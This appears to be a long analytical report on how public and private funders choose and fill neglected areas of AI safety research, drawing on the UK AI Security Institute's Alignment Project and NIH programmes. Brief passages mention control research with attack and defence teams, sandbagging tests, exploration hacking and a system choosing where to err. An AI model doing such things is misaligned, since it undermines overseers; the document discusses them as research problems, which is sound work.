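A sceptic would say that funders and researchers have searched for gaps for years, so most of the good ones have been filled. The 2018 selection model gives a reason to expect this, and that reason becomes stronger over time. Suppose half of all empty areas are initially good prospects, and each year researchers enter 30 per cent of the remaining good areas and 5 per cent of the remaining bad ones. After four years, 24 per cent of the good areas and 81 per cent of the bad ones are still empty, so the chance that a remaining gap is good has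 fallen from 50 to 23 per cent.

But this result depends on good areas filling much faster than bad ones. If a good area needs skills that nobody has hired for, or a first team willing to pay for everyone's tools, it might have only a 10 per cent chance of being filled each year. An area still empty after four years would then have a 45 per cent chance of being good, hardly less than at the start. If good areas filled as slowly as bad ones, we could learn nothing about an area's prospects from the fact that it is empty.

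The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest for a problem that appears on many lists, suits existing staff and takes few resources to start, and weak for one that few people have heard of, such as AI control in 2022. Automated moral philosophy falls in between. It has been on a public list for four years, and there are serious doubts about it. Some critics think moral philosophy makes no progress, while others think any sufficiently capable AI will be good at it without special effort. But few organisations have the staff to try, so the continued lack of work on it is only mild evidence that the critics are right.

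### What could fill the gaps?

The remedy with the best experimental support is to make one organisation the obvious candidate. Przepiorka and Diekmann also ran their game with one victim who could recover the money for 25 units, while the others needed 35. The victim with the lower cost paid 88 per cent of the time in groups of two and 73 per cent in groups of five, and the others nearly always left it to that person. By the last five rounds, the rates were 90 and 84 per cent. The visible difference in cost was enough for the players to coordinate without an appointed leader.

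Research organisations cannot easily see one another's costs, and they don't get 15 rounds of practice. They would probably have to name an owner openly, for example by agreeing that the director's non-profit will build the sandbagging tasks. Everyone else might then stay away even if she makes no progress, so they could also agree that her claim lapses unless she publishes a first version within six months.

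Advance commitments can reduce what a team loses by going first. In the three-year example, a director who expects nobody else to move needs slightly more than 3 extra points to go first. If she thinks another team might move, she needs more than 9. A funder could promise extra staff worth 10 points for building the test environment, and it should promise them to only one team, because otherwise all four might build their own. The teams could also commit to sharing the work. If each spent a quarter of the first year on the environment, and the work divided perfectly, each would do 30.75 points of good over three years, compared with 27 if they all stayed where they were.

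Funders with different values help when an area is empty because most people don't care about its results. If each of five funders has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to support such an area, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent. If all five think alike, it is still 10 per cent. Organisations with unusual views can also help. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed in a June 2026 interview that the leading AI companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. His new non-profit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected approaches. This variety doesn't help with problems that no funder has heard of.

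A reserved budget is money that a funder or director sets aside for neglected areas before comparing them with familiar ones. It can be worthwhile even if the sceptic is right about most gaps. Suppose there is a 23 per cent chance that an area is good, in which case a full project would do 40 points of good. A bad area yields nothing, and the project would take up staff who could do 12 points of good elsewhere. Starting the full project at once is a mistake, because its expected value is only 9.2 points. But if a short study costing 1 point could reveal whether the area is good, the director would start the project only in that case, and the study would be worth

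0.23 × (40 − 12) − 1 = 5.4 points.

A real study would be less reliable and so less valuable. Scher recommended investigating all five proposed areas further to find out whether they were worth pursuing. Hendrycks reported a similar view, that funders should explore cyberdefence before making large commitments to it.

Applicants may relabel existing projects to fit a reserved budget. A funder that set aside money for "multi-agent safety" could pay for ordinary agent testing with two agents instead of one. The funder could reduce this problem by reserving the money for specific unanswered questions, and by asking applicants what they would work on if it turned them down.

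## How do public AI safety programmes choose what to fund?

A public programme can fund research that companies couldn't sell and that few donors know about, but it has to explain its choices to taxpayers. The UK AI Security Institute, which began work in November 2023, has explained more of its choices than most public programmes. It has published the factors it uses to choose which risks to work on, a method for finding gaps in alignment research, and the rules of a £27 million fund that pays outsiders to help fill those gaps.

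### Three criteria for choosing risks

In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute says it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI capabilities make much worse, and solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver. The first factor corresponds to importance in the three-factor framework, and the third is a test of comparative advantage. The list doesn't include neglectedness or tractability, though the institute doesn't present it as complete.

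The institute's work on crime shows how being part of government can help. Staff work with the Home Office, police and security agencies to map how criminals might use AI. With government partners, they wrote requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large dataset, and put them to several models. A language model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A university could do the grading but would find it harder to learn which crimes worry the police. The institute acknowledges that the test uses only text and single requests, and measures only whether a model complies.

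A director can use these criteria to predict what the institute will do itself. Tests for hidden abilities fit all three, because a hidden ability could be dangerous, it matters most in the strongest models, and the institute has priority access to those. The institute already has a team that tries to bring out the full abilities of the models it tests, so a director planning a sandbagging project should talk to that team first. AI welfare does not fit the first criterion, so she can expect the institute not to work on it. She can be less sure which sensitive subjects the institute is neglecting, because it keeps some of its methods and goals secret.

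In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave as the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving says that some of its research is good because it happens inside government, and some because the institute is an independent organisation with talented people. When he left Google DeepMind to join it, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which he now considers a mistake. Companies are the best place for work that needs full access to the strongest models, and their researchers can easily come to believe that this work matters most. If he is right, companies could each follow their comparative advantage and still all neglect the same problems.

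Irving also explains why the institute's methods vary with how far away a risk is. Companies already have safeguards against users who want help making biological weapons, so the institute can try to break them. No developer had such defences when the institute began its research on control, so its researchers had to split into two teams, one simulating the defences and the other attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Alignment is harder to test because people disagree about what the threat is, so the institute developed a different method for it.

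### Finding the missing steps in a safety argument

*UK AISI's Alignment Team* (AI Security Institute, 2025) starts from a coordination problem. Which alignment research is most useful depends on what other researchers are doing, and the links between areas are hard to see. Researchers therefore turn to problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others, even those required for a complete solution.

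The team's remedy has five steps:

1. Take a promising proposal for aligning AI systems.
2. Sketch the argument that a system built this way would be safe, which engineers call a safety case.
3. Look for claims in the sketch that nobody can yet support.
4. Restate each one as a problem in an existing discipline, such as game theory or theoretical computer science.
5. Find experts in that discipline who do not work on alignment, and pay them to work on the problem.

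The team's example is debate, which trains an AI system through a game that honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims, and all four have gaps.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training taught the system to play the game well | A way to stop the system from avoiding behaviour that training would reward (exploration hacking) |
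| The game rewards correct answers | Protection against arguments too complex to refute, and against systematic errors by human judges |
| The system behaves similarly once people use it | Methods that continue training as conditions change |
| Being correct most of the time is safe enough | A safeguard for cases where one dishonest answer could do great harm |

The second claim shows how a worry about AI becomes a computer science problem. In some forms of debate, a dishonest player can quickly build an argument that an honest player could refute only with exponentially more work. Suppose that an argument with n steps takes n² units of work to build and 2ⁿ to refute. With 30 steps, the dishonest player does 900 units of work and the honest player needs more than a billion. Complexity theorists study gaps like this, and their task here is to change the rules of debate so that defending an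 honest answer takes a feasible amount of work.

The fourth claim fails because a guaranteed error rate does not limit which answers a system gets wrong. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a system is right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the system makes about 1,000 errors in a million answers. If these errors are random, most will probably be harmless. But a system that could choose where to fail might get the few most important answers wrong without exceeding the permitted rate.

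Splitting the argument up also lets people work in parallel. For example, the argument still lacks a way to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on that without having to understand the entire network, while theorists assume that work will succeed and continue working on debate. The team thinks that most of its open questions can be tackled separately, and that there are already enough known problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

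The method depends on starting with a good proposal. A commenter under the post did not expect debate to succeed, but thought work on many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. He was less sure about systematic human error, because describing how people go wrong in enough detail could become as hard as the whole alignment problem. In reply, the team suggested assuming only that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, then designing a debate that reports uncertainty whenever those errors could change the answer.

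A safety case shows only what a particular proposal lacks, and this limitation is harder to fix. If no proposal deals with, say, the combined behaviour of thousands of agents, no sketch will show that it is missing. The method is therefore better at filling gaps in known approaches than at finding problems nobody has identified. Sketching safety cases for very different proposals would help, and the team planned to sketch one for automated alignment research after the one for debate.

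### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Applicants could usually ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, with free computing and advice from alignment researchers. The organisers write in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that they "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

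Experts may disagree with the institute's priorities. Much of its agenda is theoretical, and theory about why deep learning works ranked near the bottom in the 2025 expert survey. The field may underrate theory, as the institute thinks, or the institute may overrate it. Because the institute has stated its view, people can later judge that view by what the theorists achieve.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13. By then, new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) gives the same total and adds that the 60 projects are in eight countries.

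The first-round winners cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, a range that matches the institute's plan. The projects it describes match the plan to different degrees. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives to AI systems and study what happens when designers decide what a system remembers and forgets. This project is close to the original idea of giving a missing problem to another discipline. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

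The third project is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. One component proposes hypotheses, and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The alignment team had named Scientist AI as an existing research agenda in 2025, so the grant may well be a good one, but it expands work by people already in the field. Bengio is also one of the fund's seven expert advisers. The application rules call for a final panel independent of the staff who helped an applicant, but they don't cover advisers whose own organisations apply.

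Three projects are too few to show how the money is divided among areas. The institute has published the full list of winners, so a researcher could assign each project to an area on the agenda and count the projects in each, as others have done with conference papers. For the debate example, it would be more useful to count the missing steps that someone is now working on.

The agenda may have influenced the result. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* states that some subjects have more detail because the team or its collaborators had worked on them, and that the level of detail does not indicate importance. Yet applicants earned marks for a well-defined problem and for outputs in line with the priorities. Suppose one area has ten described problems and another, equally important, has a single paragraph. Applicants in the first can copy the institute's definition of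 a gap, while those in the second have to write their own and persuade the panel that it matters. The better-described area is likely to produce more winning proposals even if every assessor is fair.

The length of the grants may also make it harder to attract newcomers, because short grants suit people who already have a post and some spare time. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the institute funds directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Applicants at a webinar asked how they could recruit anyone in time. If a university needs five months to hire a researcher and the newcomer needs three to learn about alignment, a six-month project will end before any research begins.

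### Companies as partners

The coalition behind the Alignment Project includes governments and charities as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Pooling resources makes two members less likely to fund the same proposal, but it also gives companies a part in a fund that is supposed to support ideas they neglect.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won and would only let the fund support more proposals that had passed assessment. OpenAI added that outside teams could pursue ideas that did not fit any one organisation's plans, and that such research would matter if today's main methods stopped working.

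Partners can still influence the outcome, because the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. How much this matters depends on whether other funders can pay for the projects a partner passes over. If £27 million were split evenly among 60 projects, each would get £450,000, and OpenAI's share would cover about 12. If OpenAI chose its 12 favourites from a list that all the partners had approved, the others could pay for the remaining 48, and the same 60 projects would go ahead. OpenAI's preferences would change the result only if it liked fewer than 12 of them, or if the partners disagreed about which projects to approve.

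A company could have more influence over the next agenda than over individual grants. Officials who hope for another £5.6 million may hesitate to list a subject that would embarrass the donor, and nobody outside the programme would notice the omission. A simple precaution would be for companies to commit money for several years before anyone writes the list of priorities. Publishing which partner paid for which project would also help, because outsiders could check whether companies avoided funding certain subjects.

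OpenAI's funding of theory is mild evidence that it doesn't only want work useful to its products. OpenAI describes the grant as complementing its internal alignment work, but it could have cut its own spending on similar research by the same amount. Only its internal budgets would show whether total spending on this research increased.

Another British programme is set to depend more heavily on companies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reports that a new national programme on AI and biosecurity will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about 35 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, although credits probably cost a company less than their face value. When a large part of a public research programme relies on a company's models, the company can affect the research by changing the terms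 of access, even if it never comments on a grant.

### The cost of applying

A competition with 800 applicants takes up a lot of research time. The Alignment Project limited this by running its competition in two stages. Applicants first described the problem, deliverables and budget in no more than about 1,200 words. Only the 101 shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal, and each was to get four weeks of help from a research sponsor.

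Nobody has published how long the applications took, but a rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the first form takes five working days and a full proposal another 20. The total is then

800 × 5 + 101 × 20 = 6,020 days,

or about 27 years of work at 220 days a year. Three-quarters of it would go into proposals that failed. If a year of research costs £100,000, the grants pay for 270 years of work, so applying uses up a tenth as much time as the fund buys. Had all 800 applicants written a full proposal at the start, the figure would have been 73 years.

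Some of that effort is useful, because writing a proposal can improve an idea, and a rejected applicant may find money elsewhere. It can also serve the fund's purpose if an economist spends a week thinking about alignment for the first time. But applicants have reason to enter even when the field gains little from one more proposal. On the same assumptions, an average applicant spends about 7.5 days for a 7.5 per cent chance of £450,000, an expected value of nearly £34,000. With a fixed budget, most of that expected gain comes at other applicants' expense.

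Larger public funders have the same problem. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* (2026) describes very high application numbers and low success rates at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder and a partner in the Alignment Project. From October 2026, UKRI will introduce eight measures. They include limiting applications to some competitions, testing a first sift in which staff can reject proposals without outside review, and having applicants review one another more often. UKRI will also run an AI system on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made.

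These measures save time, but some could hurt neglected areas. Staff with ten minutes per proposal may reject unfamiliar subjects more readily than popular ones, and an AI system that matches past decisions may favour the same subjects. UKRI could check for this by sending a random sample of the rejected proposals to full review and seeing how many the reviewers would have funded.

### A second round that did not open

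When the first grants came out in February 2026, the government said a second round would open that summer. But by August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The notice gives no reason, but people who had run the fund were leaving. Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution, and more researchers from the AI Security Institute are joining them. The institute has not abandoned the subject, and in October 2026 it was advertising for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents, a post it listed under alignment. A fund that depends on a few specialists can stop when they leave, even if the money and the problem remain.

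Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches. Its founders argue that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They chose to stay outside the companies partly to keep their research varied, and partly so they could warn others if they found alignment was too hard. They admit that hiring experienced researchers may make it harder for other groups to find any.

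Resolution, a non-profit, also has far more money than the Alignment Project, the public fund its founders left. Its grant, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), is more than four times the £27 million ($34 million by Business Today's conversion) that the Alignment Project gave to 60 projects. Private funding has overtaken public funding very quickly. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) that Coefficient Giving had put only about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before.

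This should affect what the institute funds next. When it called certain theoretical areas underrated in 2025, no large organisation was dedicated to alignment theory. If much of Resolution's $160 million goes into those areas, they may still be undervalued, but the institute's next million would probably do less good there. A director who relied on the 2025 list today could easily move into an area just as it filled up. The institute could look at work Resolution does not plan to do, such as training people at the start of their careers.

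The government's new money has gone mainly to risks that are already visible. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) links the October 2026 package to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. techUK puts the security part at more than £415 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence projects and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. None of this is earmarked for alignment grants, though the institute could use part of its share for them. The priorities fit its criteria of severity and national security, but they mean that long-term alignment research has to compete for funding with risks that ministers can see in the news.

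### One large bet and many small ones

Unlike the Alignment Project, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put its £59 million into one way of building AI with mathematical assurances of safety. Delaney and colleagues counted the programme as safety by design. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (the mathematics of structures and the relations between them), formal verification (proving that software meets its specification), and how such tools would fit into society.

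For £59 million, the Alignment Project could have funded about 130 more projects of average size. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995¹³⁰ = 48%.

ARIA's programme would need almost a 50% chance of success to match that. But 130 small teams might have no chance of building something that needs mathematicians, programmers and engineers to work together for years. If so, a single programme is the only way to attempt it.

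The two programmes overlap because the Alignment Project also supports research on guarantees. Two of its advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise that aim in statements published by the AI Security Institute. ARIA is also one of the fund's partners. When the project began, ARIA's Nora Ammann said in a UK government press release that she hoped for joint work on mathematically rigorous assurances that would complement Safeguarded AI. As a partner, ARIA has a chance to see proposals close to its own programme before both programmes pay for the same work.

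### How national institutes divide the work

Public bodies in different countries have specialised more by legal powers than by research area. The American and British institutes test models for dangerous properties before release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers in August 2026 over the developers of the most advanced models. The June 2026 US order covers tests for cyber abilities and lets agencies have models up to 30 days early.

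The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart therefore do much of the same work on the same models. As with the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other, this is useful if the two institutes test differently, but wasteful if each spends its 30 days building the same test. Founders Pledge says that all these agencies are small teams that need to grow quickly, so they have few people to spare for repetition. The two institutes could divide the first tests, with one taking cyber-attacks and the other biology, for example, and then each repeat a sample of the other's. National security makes this harder, since a government may not want to rely on another country to tell it what a model can do.

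The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, run by the research organisation CIFAR, funds four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project. The projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each gets $165,000 for one year, possibly followed by a second. Canada benefits from a large international competition without running one. But it funds researchers in one country rather than a research area, so the arrangement shares the cost and leaves the coalition to choose the subjects.

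National budgets can also distort that choice. Suppose a country can pay only for its own researchers and has money for four projects, but only two of its applicants are among the best 60. The coalition must either leave some money unspent or fund two weaker proposals. The loss is small while national shares are small, and a country might contribute nothing if its taxpayers' money had to go abroad.

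### Would the research have happened anyway?

The institute can count its applicants and grants, but those figures don't show whether the research would have happened without its money. Its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The institute's Alignment Project scores proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, but not on whether the work depends on the grant.

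What rejected applicants do next is better evidence of whether grants make a difference than what applicants say, since few would admit that they could manage without the money. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, from teams that had already spent weeks on their ideas. The institute could ask those teams two years later whether they did the research anyway. If 12 had done much the same project, that would suggest that about 71 per cent of the funded projects would not have happened without a grant (their "additionality"). With only 41 teams, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 14 percentage points either way.

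That estimate would probably be too high, because the panel presumably preferred stronger proposals, which find other funders more easily. The institute should have the teams' scores, so it could reduce the bias by comparing teams just above the funding cutoff with those just below. This would leave perhaps ten teams on each side, too few for a firm answer. Combining several rounds or funds would help, which is another reason to regret the missing second round.

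The data should also cover researchers' careers. The fund set out to bring in researchers who had never considered alignment, so the institute would need to know how many winners had already published on it, and how many are still working on it two years after their grants end. An economist who writes one alignment paper and returns to studying auctions has contributed something, but much less than one who stays and trains students. The same figures for rejected applicants would show how many would have moved into alignment without help.

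Finally, some of the £27 million may not be new money, because the other partners may have cut their own alignment grants when they joined the coalition. Each partner could publish its total spending on AI safety research for the three years before and after it joined. Those totals could change for other reasons, but without them nobody can tell how much of the money is new.

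## What have public programmes in other fields shown about filling gaps?

The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent for anyone to know whether they changed what researchers do. Public funders in medicine and industry have tried to fill gaps for decades, and economists and biologists have measured some of the results.

### The price of changing a researcher's direction

Most applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, choose their own topics. NIH also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a narrow topic such as treating opioid abuse or children's brain tumours. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers puts the amount at roughly $2 million to $3 million per call. NIH staff told Myers that they write these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH has no active grants, although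 requests from Congress also influence the calls.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls, making 20.2 million pairs, and measured how closely each call resembled the scientist's earlier papers. He then looked at who applied. If scientists apply to calls far from their earlier work only when those calls offer much more money, the extra money is a measure of their reluctance to change direction.

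Scientists applied in only about 5 of every 10,000 possible pairs of a scientist and a funding call. In one version of the analysis, applications per 10,000 pairs rose by about 17.5 (give or take 1.4) when a call was one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work, and by 4.1 (give or take 1.0) when its budget was one standard deviation larger. Similarity therefore mattered about four times as much as budget. In other versions that used the same scale and accounted for the number of expected rivals, it mattered between three and six times as much.

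Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft of Myers's paper, which found that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a small shift. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. In his 2019 summary, Myers estimated that a 30 per cent change of direction would take about $4 million, more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

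These prices are in expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If an AI safety funder offers $500,000 grants and one applicant in ten wins, applying is worth $50,000. To make applying worth four times as much, the funder could offer $2 million at the same odds or give $500,000 grants to four applicants in ten, and either would quadruple its spending per applicant.

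Myers estimates that NIH's targeted grants were about 9 per cent larger than comparable open ones in their first year, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 12 per cent. This is far less than paying four times as much. NIH can pay so little extra because most applicants already work close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

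A funder can also adapt the problem to the researcher's existing skills. The AI Security Institute does this when it restates a missing step in a safety argument as a question in game theory or complexity theory. A game theorist can work on such a question using mostly methods she already knows, so she should need less money than she would to become an alignment researcher. This works only if the restated question still matters for safety, and the specialists who answer it may be unable to judge whether it does.

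Myers noticed that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change subject. Grants nearly always pay for research, so a scientist needs a project in the new area before she can get money to learn about it. In AI safety, training fellowships such as MATS come close to paying people to change subject. A similar fellowship for established professors would cost more but might suit areas that need skills the field lacks.

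### Did the grants change what winners studied?

A targeted call may only find people who would have done the research anyway. Myers tested this by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

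The quality of the work does not seem to have suffered. In Myers's fullest comparison, targeted and open grants each raised the average impact factor of the journals where winners published by about 7 per cent. Each estimate has a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged that the two kinds of grant had quite similar costs and benefits. The published version is slightly more favourable to targeted calls, because the scientists who apply to them may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

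Evidence from Sweden is less encouraging. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They measured how similar the papers of winners, rejected applicants and comparable non-applicants were to the text of the call, both before and after it. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but the difference between winners and rejected applicants was not statistically significant.

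To illustrate this pattern, suppose similarity is scored from 0 to 100 and everyone starts at 20. After the call, winners and rejected applicants both reach 30, while non-applicants reach 22. The money seems to have had no effect, since rejected applicants changed just as much without it. Applying seems to have raised similarity by 8 points compared with not applying. Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal can give people new ideas and collaborators, and that some rejected applicants find other money or do a smaller version of the project.

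But the 8 points could also appear if the scientists who applied were already turning to the subject. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with similar non-applicants, but matching on past work can't fully account for private plans. If writing a proposal changes people's interests, the Alignment Project may have influenced many of the 740 applicants it turned down, but if applicants were already moving into the subject, it may have changed little even for the 60 winners. A funder could test this by randomly choosing which of several hundred suitable researchers to invite personally, then comparing what the invited and uninvited ones publish.

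The two studies also differ on grant winners. Myers found that a grant brought winners' work closer to the call, while Mancuso and Broström found no clear effect. Myers's comparison probably isolates the effect of the grant better, because it relies on differences in luck between equally good proposals. The Swedish result may still be right about Sweden, where rejected applicants may have found it easier to get money elsewhere.

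NIH (2026) reports that narrow funding calls occasionally attracted very few applications or none, which wasted staff time. It says the calls may also have disadvantaged early-career researchers and poorer institutions, because they find it harder to change direction quickly. NIH's institutes can still issue targeted calls when they have a strong need, and they announce these in advance so that researchers can prepare. An AI safety funder could do the same, and count expressions of interest before committing money.

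### Gaps that everyone can see

Biologists have had a draft list of human genes since 2000, so they can look up which ones nobody studies, but knowing about these gaps has not been enough to fill them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that 27 per cent of the genes that code for proteins had never been the subject of a full paper. They estimated from recent trends that it would take at least five more decades to study every gene sufficiently.

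To find out what made some genes popular, Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how many papers each of 12,948 genes had, using 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene. The rank correlation between the predictions and the actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Just 15 features gave almost the same correlation, 0.61. They include the gene's length and the amount of its product in various tissues, which biologists had long suspected of making a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87.

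A gene's importance for disease was a weaker predictor of how much attention it got. What researchers knew about genes and disease predicted NIH spending with a correlation of 0.43, and adding that knowledge to the main model raised its correlation only from 0.70 to 0.73. Researchers also continued to focus on genes that had been studied early. The 16 per cent of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

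These are correlations, and popular genes do tend to matter more. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in large genetic surveys, but the gap in attention was thirteenfold. Data that could guide experiments already existed for 83 per cent of the genes without a paper. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that whatever kept people from discovering these genes early would no longer prevent closer study.

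A long-standing gap can be the result of an obstacle that has since gone, which qualifies the sceptic's argument that such a gap is probably a bad prospect. A director who finds an empty area in AI safety should ask what kept people out and whether it still does. If academics avoided a question because they couldn't afford to run large models, and a fund now offers free computing, the past neglect is weak evidence of how the work would go today.

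Researchers may even find a neglected subject and then drop it. In 2024, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* traced where ignored genes disappear in studies that measure thousands of genes at once. The experiments often identified these genes, but scientists shifted their attention to well-known ones when they wrote up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found the same pattern in research on a new disease, although it covers only the early part of the pandemic and could not judge how much each gene mattered.

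AI safety teams could do this too. A team that tests agents for deception might see two of them settle into an odd exchange, and leave it out because the paper is about deception. Funders could ask grantees for a page on results they noticed but did not pursue. This would take almost no effort and might reveal problems that nobody has listed.

NIH grants for "innovative" or "exploratory" work did not correct the imbalance in which genes get studied. Stoeger and colleagues found that research funded by these grants closely followed the pattern in the rest of the literature, in which 5 per cent of genes accounted for half the publications. They called for stable, long-term support for people who study the unknown. A formal reply, *Far away from the lamppost*, pointed out that programmes to fund risky research on neglected genes already existed.

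### Paying for work on neglected proteins

NIH ran one such programme, Illuminating the Druggable Genome, from 2014 to 2023. The "druggable genome" is the set of genes whose proteins could in principle bind a drug. According to Sharma (2024), in *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program*, there are more than 4,500 of these proteins, and existing medicines target a few hundred of them. The pilot phase cost $25.5 million and the main phase $71 million.

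NIH classed a protein as understudied if it had few or no publications and no funding through NIH's standard research grant. A director might use similar counts to look for neglected research areas. But NIH applied this test only within three protein families in which drugs already work well: kinases, ion channels and G-protein-coupled receptors. Because it first chose areas where success would be useful and fairly likely, NIH avoided much of the risk of picking subjects that are neglected because they are unpromising.

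Much of the work went into tools that make later research cheaper. The NIH paper *The Illuminating the Druggable Genome program developed resources* describes a database that combines more than 80 sources on human proteins, and a search site, Pharos, that sorts every protein into one of four levels. The top level contains the targets of approved drugs, and the bottom level contains proteins about which almost nothing is known. The programme also supplied chemical probes and worked with another NIH programme on mice that lack particular ion channels. Like the shared test environment in the earlier example, these tools had start-up costs that no single laboratory wanted to bear, and NIH paid them.

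It also gave small grants to outside scientists to collect preliminary data on a neglected protein. Sharma counts 98 of these awards, which covered more than 120 proteins and had produced over 60 papers by January 2024. Some led to bigger projects. One group found that a protein called RIOK3 plays a part in inflammation, then worked with a company on molecules that bind to RIOK3 and might treat a form of lupus. The group would have found it much harder to compete for a standard grant without preliminary data. *Functional unknomics* notes that funders and peer reviewers are more likely to support research on proteins that others have already studied.

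Sharma coordinated the programme, and her report lists its achievements without a comparison group. She says that interest in these protein families has grown. Her count of new publications sensibly excludes those by the programme's own grantees, so it shows whether anyone else took up the work without the programme's money. But interest might have grown without the programme. Suppose outsiders' papers on the chosen proteins rose from 200 a year to 300, while papers on equally neglected proteins in other families rose from 200 to 280. Then about 20 of the extra 100 papers could be attributed to the programme.

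*A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, a 2025 study, finds that the bias towards well-studied proteins has stayed high despite several attempts to spread attention more evenly, including the programme. This is weak evidence about the programme itself, which covered only three families of human proteins. But it suggests that a gap in one area can be filled without changing how a field chooses its subjects.

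An AI safety funder could copy the small grants quite easily. It might offer 50 teams $50,000 each for a first result in areas with hardly any papers, and keep a larger sum for the projects that work. To learn whether the grants help, it should list a second set of equally neglected areas at the start, leave those unfunded, and count the people working in each set three years later.

### Choosing proteins for their novelty

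The Protein Structure Initiative, also funded by the NIH, came closer to choosing targets only because they were neglected. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which biologists use to work out what it does. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, and once the shape of one member is known, computers can often model the others. *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* (Marsden, Lewis and Orengo, 2007) describes the Initiative's main rule, which was to target families in which nobody had yet determined the shape of any member.

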